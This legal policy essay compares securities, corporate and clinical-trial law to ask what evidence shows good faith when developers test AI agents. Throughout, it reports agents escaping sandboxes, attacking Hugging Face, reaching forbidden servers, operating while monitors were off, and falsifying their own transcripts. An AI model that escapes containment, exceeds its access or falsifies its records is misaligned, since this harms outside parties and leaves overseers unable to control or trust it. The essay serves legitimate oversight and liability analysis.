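Punitive damages are awarded in addition to compensation, to punish the defendant, and they usually depend on the defendant's state of mind. Under California's Civil Code, the claimant needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". Malice includes despicable conduct in willful and conscious disregard of other people's rights or safety. A company pays punitive damages for an employee's conduct only if an officer, director or managing agent committed, authorized or ratified the wrong, or knowingly kept on an unfit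 employee in conscious disregard of others.

That rule makes it very important to know who at the company heard about a warning. If Larch's test lead ignored the scan and no executive heard about it, the clinic can still recover its losses but will struggle to win punitive damages. If the head of research read the scan and approved the test, the clinic has a much better chance of winning them. A drawback of the rule is that executives may be safer if bad news never reaches them. A sensible court would treat a deliberate effort to keep such news from them as evidence of conscious disregard.

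### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes many allegations about what OpenAI knew, but he sued under two laws that generally don't require the state to prove recklessness.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A practice can be fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not mean to deceive anyone. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes, while it was breaking its own internal policies and continuing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging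 its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, identifies one of those policies as the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published plan for managing severe risks, which calls for continuous monitoring.

A developer's sincere belief that the sandbox would work is a weak defense to this claim if its assurances were misleading. That belief could reduce the penalty, because California courts may consider how willful the misconduct was. Evidence that the assurances were accurate, such as test results and monitoring logs from the time, would be a proper defense.

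The other claim is public nuisance, which governments have traditionally used against harms to a whole community, such as pollution. Bonta argues that OpenAI's experiments endanger anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from them. The main remedy is abatement, which means removing a continuing danger. As under *Farmer*, OpenAI's later repairs are therefore more relevant to this claim than to a claim for damages.

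According to the complaint, OpenAI told the California Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, which the state offers as evidence of a continuing danger. The number is hard to interpret without a definition of lost control, since an agent that reached a forbidden server inside OpenAI and an agent that attacked a hospital might each count once. The Attorney General also describes later discoveries outside the company, including unauthorized access to foreign government databases that store sensitive health information. If those allegations are right, it's difficult to dismiss the Hugging Face incident as an isolated accident.

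Bonta calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This argument concerns what OpenAI should have expected, so it suits negligence and nuisance better than a charge that requires intent. The complaint also says that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped before the attack. A prosecutor alleging recklessness would eventually have to say which it was, but the state does not have to under these two laws.

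The complaint and OpenAI's technical report differ on how the company learned of its loss of control. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of it only after Hugging Face informed the company of the attack. According to the report, OpenAI's own alert came first, on July 19, and its responders connected the alert to the attack the next day, after contacting Hugging Face about credentials they had found. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives a similar sequence, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

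OpenAI's report is more detailed than the complaint, and the two accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI's own alert revealed an internal problem, and Hugging Face supplied the information that linked it to the outside attack. OpenAI's monitoring failed completely if the complaint is right, but worked several days too late if the report is. Neither account helps OpenAI much with the period before the attack, because its responders had found by July 5 that agents had taken over an internal service. An important question in the case may be whether that already counted as losing control.

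California wants a court order changing how OpenAI operates and wants the company to give up profits from the allegedly risky practices, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state is also seeking restitution for people and organizations that lost money, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000 per defendant, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total would be much larger if the court counted each person who received a misleading assurance. Even then, the court order is probably a bigger threat to OpenAI than the penalties.

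OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. A spokesperson also listed steps the company had taken since July, including publishing technical and independent reports, notifying affected organizations and strengthening its safeguards. Like its candor in August, these steps bear more on whether OpenAI needs a court order now, and perhaps on the size of any penalty, than on whether its testing was lawful in July. If other labs had identified the same challenge, OpenAI's practices may have been normal for the industry, but it also had more reason to expect the problem.

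### "The AI did it"

OpenAI has described its models' actions as unintended, and nobody at the company directed them to attack Hugging Face in July. That alone would not be a defense in a California civil case. AB 316, a state law in force since January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that they are not liable because the system caused the harm autonomously.

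The law still lets developers dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame someone else who was at fault. Larch could not defend itself by saying that the model chose the clinic, but it could say that it scanned every connection and that the supplier's records were wrong. Evidence of careful preparation would be as useful as it was before the law. Alston & Bird note that the law applies to civil liability and leaves federal criminal law unchanged. A developer charged under the CFAA could still argue that it never intended the access because the agents chose it.

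### Should care matter at all?

Some scholars would avoid most of these questions by holding developers strictly liable for escapes, so that they pay for the harm however careful they were. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite. Blasting is useful, but some debris may land in the wrong place even if everyone takes reasonable care, so the law makes the blaster pay for the damage. Porcaro argues that advanced models also create a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can remove entirely. Strict liability would spare juries from deciding what counts as reasonable care in frontier AI research. It would also give developers a financial reason to find better safeguards, instead of leaving victims to bear the costs.

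Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to activities that threaten physical harm, such as injuries and property damage, rather than financial loss and data theft. Courts might extend it, especially to a cyberattack with physical effects, or state legislatures could adopt the rule. An attack that disabled a hospital would be an easier case for applying the doctrine than the theft of benchmark answers.

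The factors courts use to identify abnormally dangerous activities raise another objection. Van der Merwe and colleagues list the size of the risk, how far reasonable care can reduce it, the activity's social value and how common the activity is. Two of these favor Porcaro, because the possible harm is large and very few companies test frontier models. But ordinary precautions might well have prevented the 2026 incidents. Anthropic could have found its open connection by checking, and OpenAI left its reasoning monitors off. Stronger evidence that a developer was negligent makes it harder to argue that reasonable care can't reduce the risk. Porcaro's case would be strongest if a model escaped from a sandbox that its developer had tested thoroughly and watched closely.

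Strict liability could also discourage testing. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts usually decline to impose it on manufacturers for dangerous objects that have left their control. If courts applied it to testing inside a company but not to released models, a developer could reduce its exposure to strict liability by testing less, even though the tests are partly meant to protect the public. Developers would still have reasons to test, including the risk of a negligence claim after release, but a legislature that wanted strict liability would do better to cover both stages.

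Under such a rule, good faith would no longer defeat the clinic's claim against Larch. But to win punitive damages, the clinic would normally still have to prove that someone senior at Larch consciously disregarded the danger, and a clean scan from the day of the test would make that very difficult.

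## What do securities and company law accept as proof of good faith?

A clean scan would help Larch because it dates from before the test, when nobody yet needed a defense. American courts and regulators have judged records like that for decades, mostly in disputes about money. They have had to decide whether a company's warnings were candid, whether an executive's advance plan was genuine, and whether a board tried at all to monitor a serious danger. AI developers keep, or should keep, similar records.

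### Warnings about a risk that has already come true

In 1995 Congress created a safe harbor for "forward-looking statements", such as revenue projections and management's plans, because it worried that fear of lawsuits was keeping managers from publishing forecasts (15 U.S.C. § 78u-5).

A forecast that turns out to be wrong can qualify for protection in two main ways. The company can label it as forward-looking and add "meaningful cautionary statements" that identify the important factors that could make it wrong. The forecast also qualifies if the claimant fails to prove that the speaker actually knew it was false or misleading, and proving recklessness is not enough. When a company made the forecast, the claimant has to prove that an executive officer made or approved it with that knowledge.

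Because the statute joins these conditions with "or", a good enough warning might protect even a forecast the executive knew was false. *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* defends that reading, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, has urged courts to consider what the company knew about the relevant historical facts.

When the federal appeals court in Washington considered a case about car navigation devices, it did not have to settle the dispute, because the company's warnings were inadequate either way. In April 2007 the chief executive of Harman International told analysts that a plan to sell 618,000 devices that year and reduce a large inventory was proceeding. Shareholders alleged that much of the inventory was already obsolete, partly because Harman had changed the design a few months earlier. Harman replied that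 it had warned investors about competition and the difficulty of launching new products.

Judge Rogers (2015), in *In re Harman International Industries, Inc. Securities Litigation*, wrote that a caution is not meaningful if it is misleading given facts already established when the company gives it. Rogers used an example from earlier cases, in which a hiker warns a companion about a ditch while knowing that the Grand Canyon is a foot away.

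Harman's position had worsened by September, when it made its next disputed forecast. It had missed its sales projection by more than 200,000 units and, according to the complaint, had agreed to sell 100,000 devices at $110 below their usual price of $350. Yet it referred investors to almost the same warnings as before. The court took this as further evidence that Harman had not tailored the warnings to the forecast. The court was deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue, so it assumed the shareholders' allegations were true. SCOTUSblog's *Harman International Industries, Inc. v. Arkansas Public Employees Retirement System* records that the Supreme Court declined to review the decision in February 2016.

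The same rule would work well for AI testing. A warning is evidence of good faith only if it accurately reflects what the developer already knows. "The model might reach the internet" is a fair warning before the first test, but it is misleading once a model has done so. An auditor could check this with little effort by comparing the risk assessments for successive tests with the log of incidents between them. If two of Larch's practice runs ended at the clinic's server and the assessment for the third repeats the paragraph written for the first, that paragraph is very weak evidence of good faith. Repeating the wording is fine if nothing has happened in between. At OpenAI, an auditor would compare any risk assessments from before the June 27 alert with any that staff wrote for the July 7 restart.

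But the safe harbor would be a poor model for a law on testing, because it depends on the investor having a choice. As Rogers explained, an adequate warning lets investors decide how much risk to take. They can refuse to buy, offer a lower price or spread their money among other companies. The clinic never saw Larch's risk assessment and could not have declined to take part, so a candid warning in Larch's files could help the clinic only if Larch acted on it.

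The actual-knowledge condition would also be a bad one to copy because, like California's rule on punitive damages, it makes executives safer when bad news doesn't reach them. And the statute creates no duty to update a forecast. That may be tolerable for a statement about next year's sales, but a developer can learn that its assessment was wrong while the test is still running.

Congress set some limits that would be worth keeping. The safe harbor applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can still act, and it excludes statements made in connection with a company's initial public offering. The first test of a much more capable model is a little like an initial public offering, because outsiders have no track record to help them judge the developer's assurances.

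### Plans made in advance

Executives often own a lot of their company's shares and usually know things about it that the public doesn't. They break the law if they trade on the basis of important information that is not yet public. Courts once disagreed about how closely the information had to be connected with the trade. In 2000 the SEC adopted Rule 10b5-1, under which being aware of the information when trading is enough.

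That alone would have made it very hard for executives to sell shares. The rule therefore includes an affirmative defense for trades under a contract, instruction or written plan that the person adopted before learning the information. The SEC's *Insider Trading Arrangements and Related Disclosures* (2022) explains that the defense is for people who can show that inside information did not factor into the decision to trade. An executive who decides in January to sell 1,000 shares every month can't have based that decision on something they learned in June.

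The defense depends on when the plan was adopted, but the original rule did not require any delay between adopting a plan and trading under it. *Gaming the System* (Larcker, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) studied 20,595 plans that executives used between January 2016 and May 2020. It compared each company's share price with its industry's over the six months after the first sale. If executives were selling for reasons unrelated to inside information, the shares should have done about as well as their industry on average.

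Shares lagged their industry by 2.5 percent when an executive's first sale came within 30 days of adopting a trading plan. They lagged by 1.5 percent when the wait was 30 to 60 days, and the pattern disappeared beyond 60 days. Plans for a single sale, about half of the sample, tended to avoid losses however long the executive had waited. Shares also did badly after executives adopted a plan and sold under it before that quarter's results came out. Larcker and colleagues cautioned that these averages could not prove any particular trade improper.

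Regulators could hardly have found the pattern by reading the filings one at a time. Executives sent 99 percent of the relevant forms to the SEC on paper between 2016 and 2019, and the agency destroyed them after 90 days. The researchers bought their data from a company that had scanned the forms. Anthropic's unread transcripts were similarly useless until somebody searched them.

The most important criminal case on these plans concerns Terren Peizer, founder of the healthcare company Ontrak. In spring 2021, Peizer knew that Ontrak was in danger of losing its largest customer. Gerut (2025), in *Former CEO sentenced to prison after first-ever prosecution for stock sales*, uses court documents to reconstruct what happened next. On May 1, Peizer texted a consultant, "What a nightmare". Three days later Peizer asked a broker about selling shares under a plan, and the broker said to wait 30 days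 before the first sale. Peizer went to another broker, whose staff recommended the same wait but did not insist on it, and began selling on the first business day after adopting the plan.

In August, Peizer adopted a second plan about an hour after Ontrak's chief negotiator confirmed that the customer would probably leave. Ontrak announced the loss six days later, and its shares fell by more than 44 percent. A jury convicted Peizer of securities fraud and insider trading in June 2024. The case was the first American insider-trading prosecution based entirely on the use of such plans, according to *Former Chairman of Nevada-Based Publicly Traded Health Care Company Found Guilty*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California. A judge sentenced him to 42 months. President Trump pardoned him in January 2026, as the law firm Willkie (2026) notes, but the pardon did not change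 what the rule requires.

Peizer's plans were written, dated and approved. The defense lawyer told Gerut that Peizer had fully disclosed them and that management and the compliance officer had approved them beforehand. But prosecutors alleged that he had falsely certified to Ontrak's finance chief that the plans had nothing to do with inside information. An approval is weak evidence of good faith if the person giving it did not know the important facts. The text messages and the time of the negotiator's call were much better evidence of what Peizer knew.

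### The 2022 amendments

The SEC tightened Rule 10b5-1 in December 2022. After adopting a trading plan, directors and senior officers now have to wait 90 days before the first trade, or until two business days after the company publishes its results for the quarter in which they adopted the plan, whichever is later, up to a maximum of 120 days. Other employees have to wait 30 days, and companies trading in their own shares don't have to wait. JD Supra's *SEC Adopts Final Amendments to Rule 10b5-1 and Related Disclosure Requirements* gives these periods and adds that directors and senior officers must state in the plan that they have no inside information and are acting in good faith.

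These rules would have barred sales under Peizer's first plan, adopted on May 10, until August 8, and sales under his second until November 11, long after the bad news was public.

The amendments also restrict overlapping plans, because an executive with several can wait for inside information and cancel the ones it makes unprofitable. Most people can use the defense for only one single-trade plan in any 12-month period. If they change the amount, price or timing of planned trades, the SEC treats the change as a new plan.

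Executives must now act in good faith for the life of the plan, whereas the older rule required good faith only when they entered into it. The SEC first proposed requiring executives to also "operate" the plan in good faith, but many companies and law firms complained that the word was unclear. The final rule requires the executive to have "acted in good faith with respect to" the plan. An executive can therefore adopt a plan in good faith in January and lose the defense in June by persuading the company to hold back bad news until after a scheduled sale.

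Much of this applies to AI testing, where a dated test plan is evidence of good faith only if the people who wrote it did not already know the fact it leaves out. Suppose Larch's test lead reads the bad scan on Thursday afternoon and an hour later files a plan that puts "connections managed by the supplier" outside the scope of the safety check. The plan predates the test, and a compliance officer may have signed it, but it is about as weak a defense as Peizer's second trading plan. A court should ask what the author had read by then and what the approver had seen, and it should treat a late change to the plan as a new decision that needs its own reasons.

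The continuing duty is also useful, because Larch could write an excellent plan and still act in bad faith during the test, for example by asking the monitoring team to hold its report until Monday so the weekend run can finish.

The analogy fails when new information arrives. An executive with a valid plan may let the sales continue after learning that the company is in trouble, and the SEC created the defense partly to allow that. But a developer that learns halfway through a test that its model has entered a stranger's server has to stop, and continuing to follow the plan would be evidence against its good faith. Cancellations also differ, because regulators have good reason to distrust executives who cancel trades selectively but should want developers to cancel a test whenever they have serious doubts about it.

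A long waiting period could make testing less safe. The ninety-day wait in securities law is useful because it lets inside information become stale, but a sandbox scan would become stale during the wait too. A sensible rule would require a developer to set the purpose and limits of a test early, so that colleagues have time to object, and to check the containment as late as possible before the test.

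A regulator would also struggle to repeat Larcker and colleagues' analysis, because they had plans from 10,123 executives in which to detect suspicious patterns, and only a handful of companies test frontier models. But each company runs many tests, so a register of when it adopted and revised its testing plans might still reveal a habit of narrowing them just before trouble.

### What missing minutes can prove

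Most large American companies have charters that protect directors from paying damages for carelessness. Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* explains that a charter cannot protect directors who act in bad faith. Shareholders who want to hold directors personally liable for a disaster therefore often have to prove bad faith. The leading cases come from Delaware, where many of these companies are incorporated, and are named after *Caremark*, a 1996 decision that directors have to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company.

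Shareholders making such a claim can argue either that the directors never set up a system for learning about serious problems, or that the directors had one and consciously ignored the information it provided. Both are hard to prove, and for years courts dismissed most of these claims before trial.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a claim against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, to proceed. The company's products were linked to an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in which three people died. Managers had received test reports of listeria in the company's plants, but the board's minutes recorded "no board-level discussion" of them, according to the law firm Skadden (2019). The court said directors have wide discretion over how to monitor a company, but they must at least "try".

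In a passage quoted in Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), the court reasoned that if a board made no effort to stay informed about a compliance issue "intrinsically critical" to the business, one may infer that it did not make the required good-faith effort. Food safety was plainly critical to a company that made only ice cream, and containment is arguably as critical to a company whose main business is building models that can break into computers.

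In 2021 Delaware's Court of Chancery reached a similar result in a case brought against Boeing's directors after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for airplane safety, did not regularly discuss it, and treated the first crash mainly as a publicity and legal problem. Managers had occasionally sent the board reports at their own discretion, but the court did not think this amounted to a system. As in *Marchand*, the court was deciding only whether the claim could proceed.

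Silence in a record is strong evidence only when people would normally have written something down. Suppose a board that discusses a contamination report mentions it in the minutes 95 percent of the time. Silence is then 20 times as likely if the board never discussed the report as if it did. But if engineers note only one hallway conversation in ten, a missing note is very weak evidence that they didn't talk. A missing entry is therefore much stronger evidence when a developer routinely records its decisions to start and restart tests. OpenAI's failure to explain the July 7 restart in its August accounts is weaker evidence than a gap in board minutes, because the company may have records that it hasn't published.

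*Marchand* has probably also made good minutes weaker evidence of careful oversight. Jones Day advised directors to make sure their records reflect the priority of critical subjects, and a board can do that without becoming more careful. An entry that says only "The board discussed AI safety" would be poor evidence of good faith. An entry is more convincing if it identifies the incident report the directors read, the question one of them asked, and what management had to bring back to the next meeting.

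The best lesson from these cases for AI testing is to examine how bad news reaches senior people. Blue Bell's managers had the listeria results, just as some people at OpenAI knew about the message board before its incident-response leaders did. A regulator could ask for the last few serious warnings from a developer's staff and check how long each took to reach someone with the authority to stop a test. It would also be useful evidence if the developer couldn't work out how long they took.

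Still, "try" is a low standard for an activity that endangers strangers. Larch's directors might meet it with a badly designed quarterly safety report that misses the open connection every time. The claim also doesn't compensate the people harmed, because shareholders bring it on the company's behalf. When Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, their insurers paid Boeing, and the victims' families had to pursue their own claims. The clinic would likewise have to sue Larch for negligence, and the board's minutes would mostly help the clinic prove which warnings Larch had received.

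## What do medical trials require of people who run dangerous experiments?

Securities law can rely heavily on disclosure because investors can choose not to invest. Volunteers in medical trials can also refuse, but they risk their health and occasionally their lives. Regulators let researchers run these trials on certain conditions, and meeting almost every condition creates a dated document. When someone is badly hurt, inspectors can compare the documents with what the researchers did.

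Many countries set similar conditions because regulators and drug companies agree on a common guideline through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The current version took effect in the EU in July 2025, and the latest consolidated text is the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026).

### Before the first dose

Researchers first write a protocol, a plan that states the trial's purpose, who may take part, what treatment they receive and when it must stop. Under the guideline, researchers may depart from the protocol without approval only to remove an immediate hazard to participants. They must document every deviation and explain the important ones. Public registries also make it harder to change a plan quietly. Inspectors can therefore judge researchers by a standard the researchers accepted before they knew the outcome. If Larch's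 protocol had required a scan before every test, the missing scan would have been a deviation that somebody had to explain. Stopping the test early to protect the clinic would also have been a deviation, but one allowed without prior approval.

An independent ethics committee, which Americans call an institutional review board, must approve the protocol before anyone enrolls. The guideline recommends at least five members, including one whose main interest is outside medical science and one from outside the institution. Only members independent of the investigator and the sponsor, the organization responsible for the trial, should vote. Researchers may answer the committee's questions but may not take part in its decision. The committee reviews the trial again at intervals that depend on the risk, and it can withdraw its approval.

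The board must also identify the documents it reviewed. Inspectors can then compare that list with the sponsor's files to find a bad result the sponsor left out of its submission. A similar list might have shown what Terren Peizer's compliance officer had seen before approving the trading plans.

Volunteers have to give informed consent. Researchers must explain the foreseeable risks, the alternatives, and the treatment or compensation available for injuries, and each volunteer signs and dates a form. If new information might change volunteers' minds about taking part, researchers must tell them promptly and record whether they still agree.

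A consent form must not release anyone from liability for negligence. Volunteers accept only the dangers that remain when researchers take proper care. This rule is stricter than the law on contracts between businesses, such as Larch and its cloud supplier.

### While the trial is running

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop a trial by ordering a clinical hold. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists the grounds, which include an unreasonable and significant risk to participants, unqualified investigators, and too little information to assess the danger. The agency can act before anyone is injured and without proving that anyone was at fault. During a hold on a running trial, no new participants may receive the drug, and those already taking it normally have to stop.

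The FDA can put a trial on hold by telephone, but must explain why in writing within 30 days. The sponsor then has to respond in writing to every deficiency the FDA identified, and the FDA has 30 days to review a complete response. The trial can't resume until the FDA gives permission.

The sponsor's response is valuable evidence because the sponsor has to explain why the repairs are good enough and send that explanation to somebody who can refuse. Under a rule like the FDA's, OpenAI would have had to write down its reasons for the July 7 restart beforehand. The drawback is delay, which could be harmful if customers are already using a model with the same dangerous ability.

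Sponsors also have to report harm quickly. *IND safety reporting*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), gives them at most 15 calendar days to report a side effect that is serious, unexpected and possibly caused by the drug, or seven if it is also fatal or life-threatening. Each report must analyze earlier, similar ones, so a sponsor can't easily present a fifth case of liver failure as the first. Sponsors don't have to admit that the drug caused the harm, which removes one reason not to report it.

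The seven-day deadline runs from when the sponsor first receives the information, but the 15-day deadline runs from when the sponsor determines that it has to report. A sponsor could therefore gain time under the 15-day deadline by deciding slowly. Regulators who want evidence of good faith should prefer deadlines that run from receipt, because an email or an alert is timestamped, but a determination may not be.

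Sponsors must also report animal and laboratory findings that suggest a significant risk to people, even if no one has been hurt. The nearest equivalent in AI testing is a model that reaches the internet during a practice run and does no damage. If a similar rule had applied to OpenAI, and the company had recognized the importance of what its staff saw in late May, it would have had to report this by about mid-June. The decision to restart on July 7 would then have been much harder to defend.

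Some trials have an independent data monitoring committee, which reviews results as they arrive and recommends whether to continue, change or stop. Doctors and patients often don't know who is receiving the drug, so the committee may be the only group able to compare treated and untreated patients. If the patients are elderly, some will have heart attacks with or without the drug, so only a comparison can show whether the drug is causing more of them.

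Data monitoring committees have less authority than ethics boards. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) explains that the sponsor sets up the committee and receives its recommendations. American drug regulations require a committee only for certain emergency research without consent, although the FDA strongly recommends one when participants risk death or serious illness. The ICH guideline only suggests that sponsors consider one.

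Even an advisory committee produces useful evidence. The FDA recommends that the committee keep minutes of every meeting and afterwards send the sponsor a written report, with reasons for any change it proposes. A sponsor that rejects advice to stop then has a dated warning in its files and can hardly claim it did not know of the danger.

The FDA doubts that committees are practical for very short trials, but suggests arrangements such as pausing before each increase in dose. Similar pauses would suit AI testing, where a run may last only a weekend. A developer could pause before giving a model more network access or replacing it with a more capable one, and have somebody outside the testing team read the results so far.

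### Three trials that went wrong

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 when he died in September 1999, four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania infused him with a modified virus carrying a gene. He had a rare liver disorder, but diet and drugs were controlling it.

FDA inspectors compared the protocol with the patients' records and found that Gelsinger's blood ammonia had been above the protocol's limit shortly before the infusion. They also found that earlier participants had suffered liver reactions so serious that the researchers were required to halt the trial and consult the agency, but had not promptly done so. The consent form omitted the deaths of monkeys that had received high doses of a similar virus. In January 2000 the FDA halted all the institute's gene-therapy trials in people.

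The U.S. Justice Department later alleged that the researchers also misrepresented the trial's results to the FDA and the ethics boards. In a 2005 settlement, two institutions each paid more than $500,000 and three researchers accepted restrictions on their clinical work. They denied the allegations, and no court decided whether anyone had been reckless.

The allegation about the liver reactions is probably the most important for AI developers. The researchers had agreed in advance that such reactions should stop the trial, so they would have struggled to argue that nobody could have recognized the danger. A developer that writes a limit into its test plan creates the same kind of evidence against itself. It would still matter whether the people running the test had noticed that the model crossed the limit.

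In a trial in London in March 2006, six healthy men received TGN1412, an antibody that acts on the immune system, and all six soon suffered organ failure. They survived, some with lasting injuries. Britain's medicines regulator found that the staff had given the correct dose of an uncontaminated drug, as the protocol required. It found some faults in the contractor's procedures and records but concluded that they had not caused the injuries. The drug had affected people in a way that the animal tests had not predicted.

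The protocol itself was dangerous. Staff dosed the volunteers about ten minutes apart, too quickly for a reaction in the first man to stop them from dosing the last. The starting dose was one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated, but the monkeys' tolerance turned out to be a poor predictor of how people would react. An expert group appointed by the British government recommended longer gaps between volunteers in high-risk first trials, and a starting dose that takes into account the smallest dose likely to have any effect in people. The FDA now cites dosing everyone at once with a drug likely to cause an unpredictable acute reaction as an example of a reason for a clinical hold.

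Following a protocol is therefore good evidence of honesty but much weaker evidence of reasonable care. The regulator and an ethics committee had approved the TGN1412 plan, which suggests that its flaw was easier to see afterwards. But waiting a day between volunteers would have been a small burden compared with six cases of organ failure, so the precaution would pass Judge Hand's test even if the chance of a severe reaction was small.

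AI developers could stagger their tests too. A cautious developer could start with a few copies of a new model and read their transcripts before adding more, instead of running hundreds of agents at once, as OpenAI did. A few agents might never develop the cooperation that emerged among hundreds, so the developer would have to increase the number in steps.

The important decision in the Rennes trial was whether to keep giving volunteers the drug after one of them fell ill. In January 2016, the French research company Biotrial was giving healthy volunteers repeated doses of BIA 10-2474, an experimental drug from the Portuguese company Bial. One volunteer fell ill on the evening of January 10 and went to hospital. The next morning, staff gave the drug to the other five who were receiving it in his group. The first volunteer died a week later, and four of the others suffered neurological harm.

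France's social affairs inspectorate found that the trial's authorization had complied with the rules, but it identified three major failings after a volunteer fell ill. Biotrial did not find out enough about his condition before it continued dosing. It did not tell the other volunteers what had happened, so they could not reconsider their consent. The companies did not formally notify the regulator until January 14. A scientific committee that the French regulator convened separately criticized the trial's plan, including the large final increase in dose and the use of doses far above those needed to block the drug's target.

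This case resembles OpenAI's more closely than the other two. The staff in Rennes knew that something had gone wrong but apparently did not connect it with the drug, much as OpenAI's on-call staff noticed a problem on June 27 but saw no need to stop the run. Failing to make a telephone call before the morning dose looks negligent, but to establish recklessness, an investigator would need evidence of what the staff suspected that night. Their suspicions would have mattered less under a simple rule that if a participant goes to hospital, nobody else receives the drug until a doctor has established why.

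### Honest error and missing records

American regulators also have a rule for judging researchers' honesty, though it covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism rather than dangerous experiments. It applies to biomedical and behavioral research supported by the Public Health Service. The Department of Health and Human Services revised the rule in *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), and all the new requirements have applied since January 2026.

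To find misconduct, an institution must prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the researcher committed fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, that this departed significantly from accepted practice, and that the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, since honest error is not misconduct.

The revised rule defines recklessness as "indifference to a known risk" of one of these kinds of misconduct. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026) explains that departing from accepted practice is not enough to prove recklessness. Failing to take enough care is not enough either, unless the researcher knew of the risk in the particular circumstances. This definition is close to the criminal-law one that the Supreme Court adopted in *Farmer*.

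Precautions matter because the definition uses the word "indifference." A researcher who knew of a risk and seriously tried to prevent it was arguably not indifferent, even if the attempt failed. Under this definition, OpenAI's repairs before the July 7 restart would count in its favor.

Investigators can learn about a researcher's state of mind from emails written at the time, file metadata and successive versions of a manuscript. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) suggests checking whether a mistake happened once or repeatedly, whether it was scientifically plausible, and whether most errors moved the data toward the researcher's hypothesis. It also recommends considering whether the researcher took reasonable steps to correct the data.

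The direction of errors is an especially useful clue to good faith. If honest mistakes are independent and equally likely to help or hurt a hypothesis, the chance that ten out of ten help it is 1 in 1,024. An auditor could apply the same reasoning to Larch's mistakes in estimating risk. If nearly all of them made a test look safer and let it start sooner, carelessness alone would be unlikely to explain them. But the auditor would have to look for errors in both directions, because a mistake that delays a test harms nobody outside the company and may never come to light.

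The revised rule treats missing records as evidence of misconduct in fewer cases than the 2005 version did. Under the eCFR text, destroyed records are evidence if the researcher intentionally or knowingly destroyed them after learning of the allegations. Records that a researcher fails to produce are evidence if the researcher claims to have them but refuses to hand them over. The 2005 version, in Fordham University's *Public Health Service Regulation*, also counted a lack of adequate records in some circumstances, including when a researcher could have kept them and recklessly did not. HHS noted that institutions may still draw other unfavorable inferences where the facts justify them.

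Under the 2024 rule, OpenAI's apparently accidental erasure of the agents' message board would not count as evidence of misconduct, because nobody had yet accused the company of anything. An investigator applying the older rule could have asked whether OpenAI was reckless in failing to keep the board.

The older approach, which draws inferences from missing records, would give AI developers more reason to keep notes. The narrower rule covers only records that were destroyed or withheld, so it gives a developer little reason to start writing down why it restarted a test. But treating every gap as suspicious would be unfair if nobody had told developers what to record. Regulators could solve both problems by specifying the essential records first and drawing inferences from gaps only afterwards.

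### Where the analogy with AI fails

Hugging Face did not consent to the testing. Medicine allows some research on people who cannot consent, such as unconscious patients who need immediate treatment, but the eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* sets strict conditions. The research must offer participants the prospect of direct benefit. Researchers must consult representatives of the communities involved and publicly disclose the plan and its risks beforehand. They must also set up an independent data monitoring committee.

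The clinic in the Larch example could not meet the first condition, because it gains nothing when a model deletes its bookings. Consultation would also be difficult, since an escaped model might reach almost any computer on the internet. Developers can fairly reply that outsiders are not meant to be participants. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses does not ask every resident of the city for consent, but it must keep the viruses inside. If developers rely on this argument, their evidence of good faith has to show how well they contain their models. American gene-therapy trials are a partial precedent, since many need approval from a biosafety committee that considers risks to people outside the trial.

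AI developers also have no equivalent of an ethics board that can refuse permission. OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for themselves when to resume testing. A large developer carries out too many runs for a board to examine each one, but a board could approve a series of tests under one protocol and require a new application when the developer introduces a more capable model, changes the sandbox or has a serious incident. Qualified reviewers with no ties to the industry may be scarce, and independent reviewers can approve a bad plan, as happened with TGN1412. Even so, each application would record what the developer knew and who wanted to go ahead.

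Harm can also spread much faster in AI testing. When researchers stop giving a drug, nobody else is exposed to it, but stopping an AI test may not remove software that the model has already installed elsewhere. The medical deadlines are therefore too long. A 15-day deadline starting from OpenAI's alert on June 27 would have fallen on July 12, a day after agents began breaking into Hugging Face. Deadlines for AI incidents would have to be measured in hours to be useful, at least when a model may still be active outside its sandbox.

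Finally, an AI model, unlike a drug, may be able to alter the records of its own trial. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified entries in their own transcripts, so a developer needs to keep its test records where the model cannot access them.

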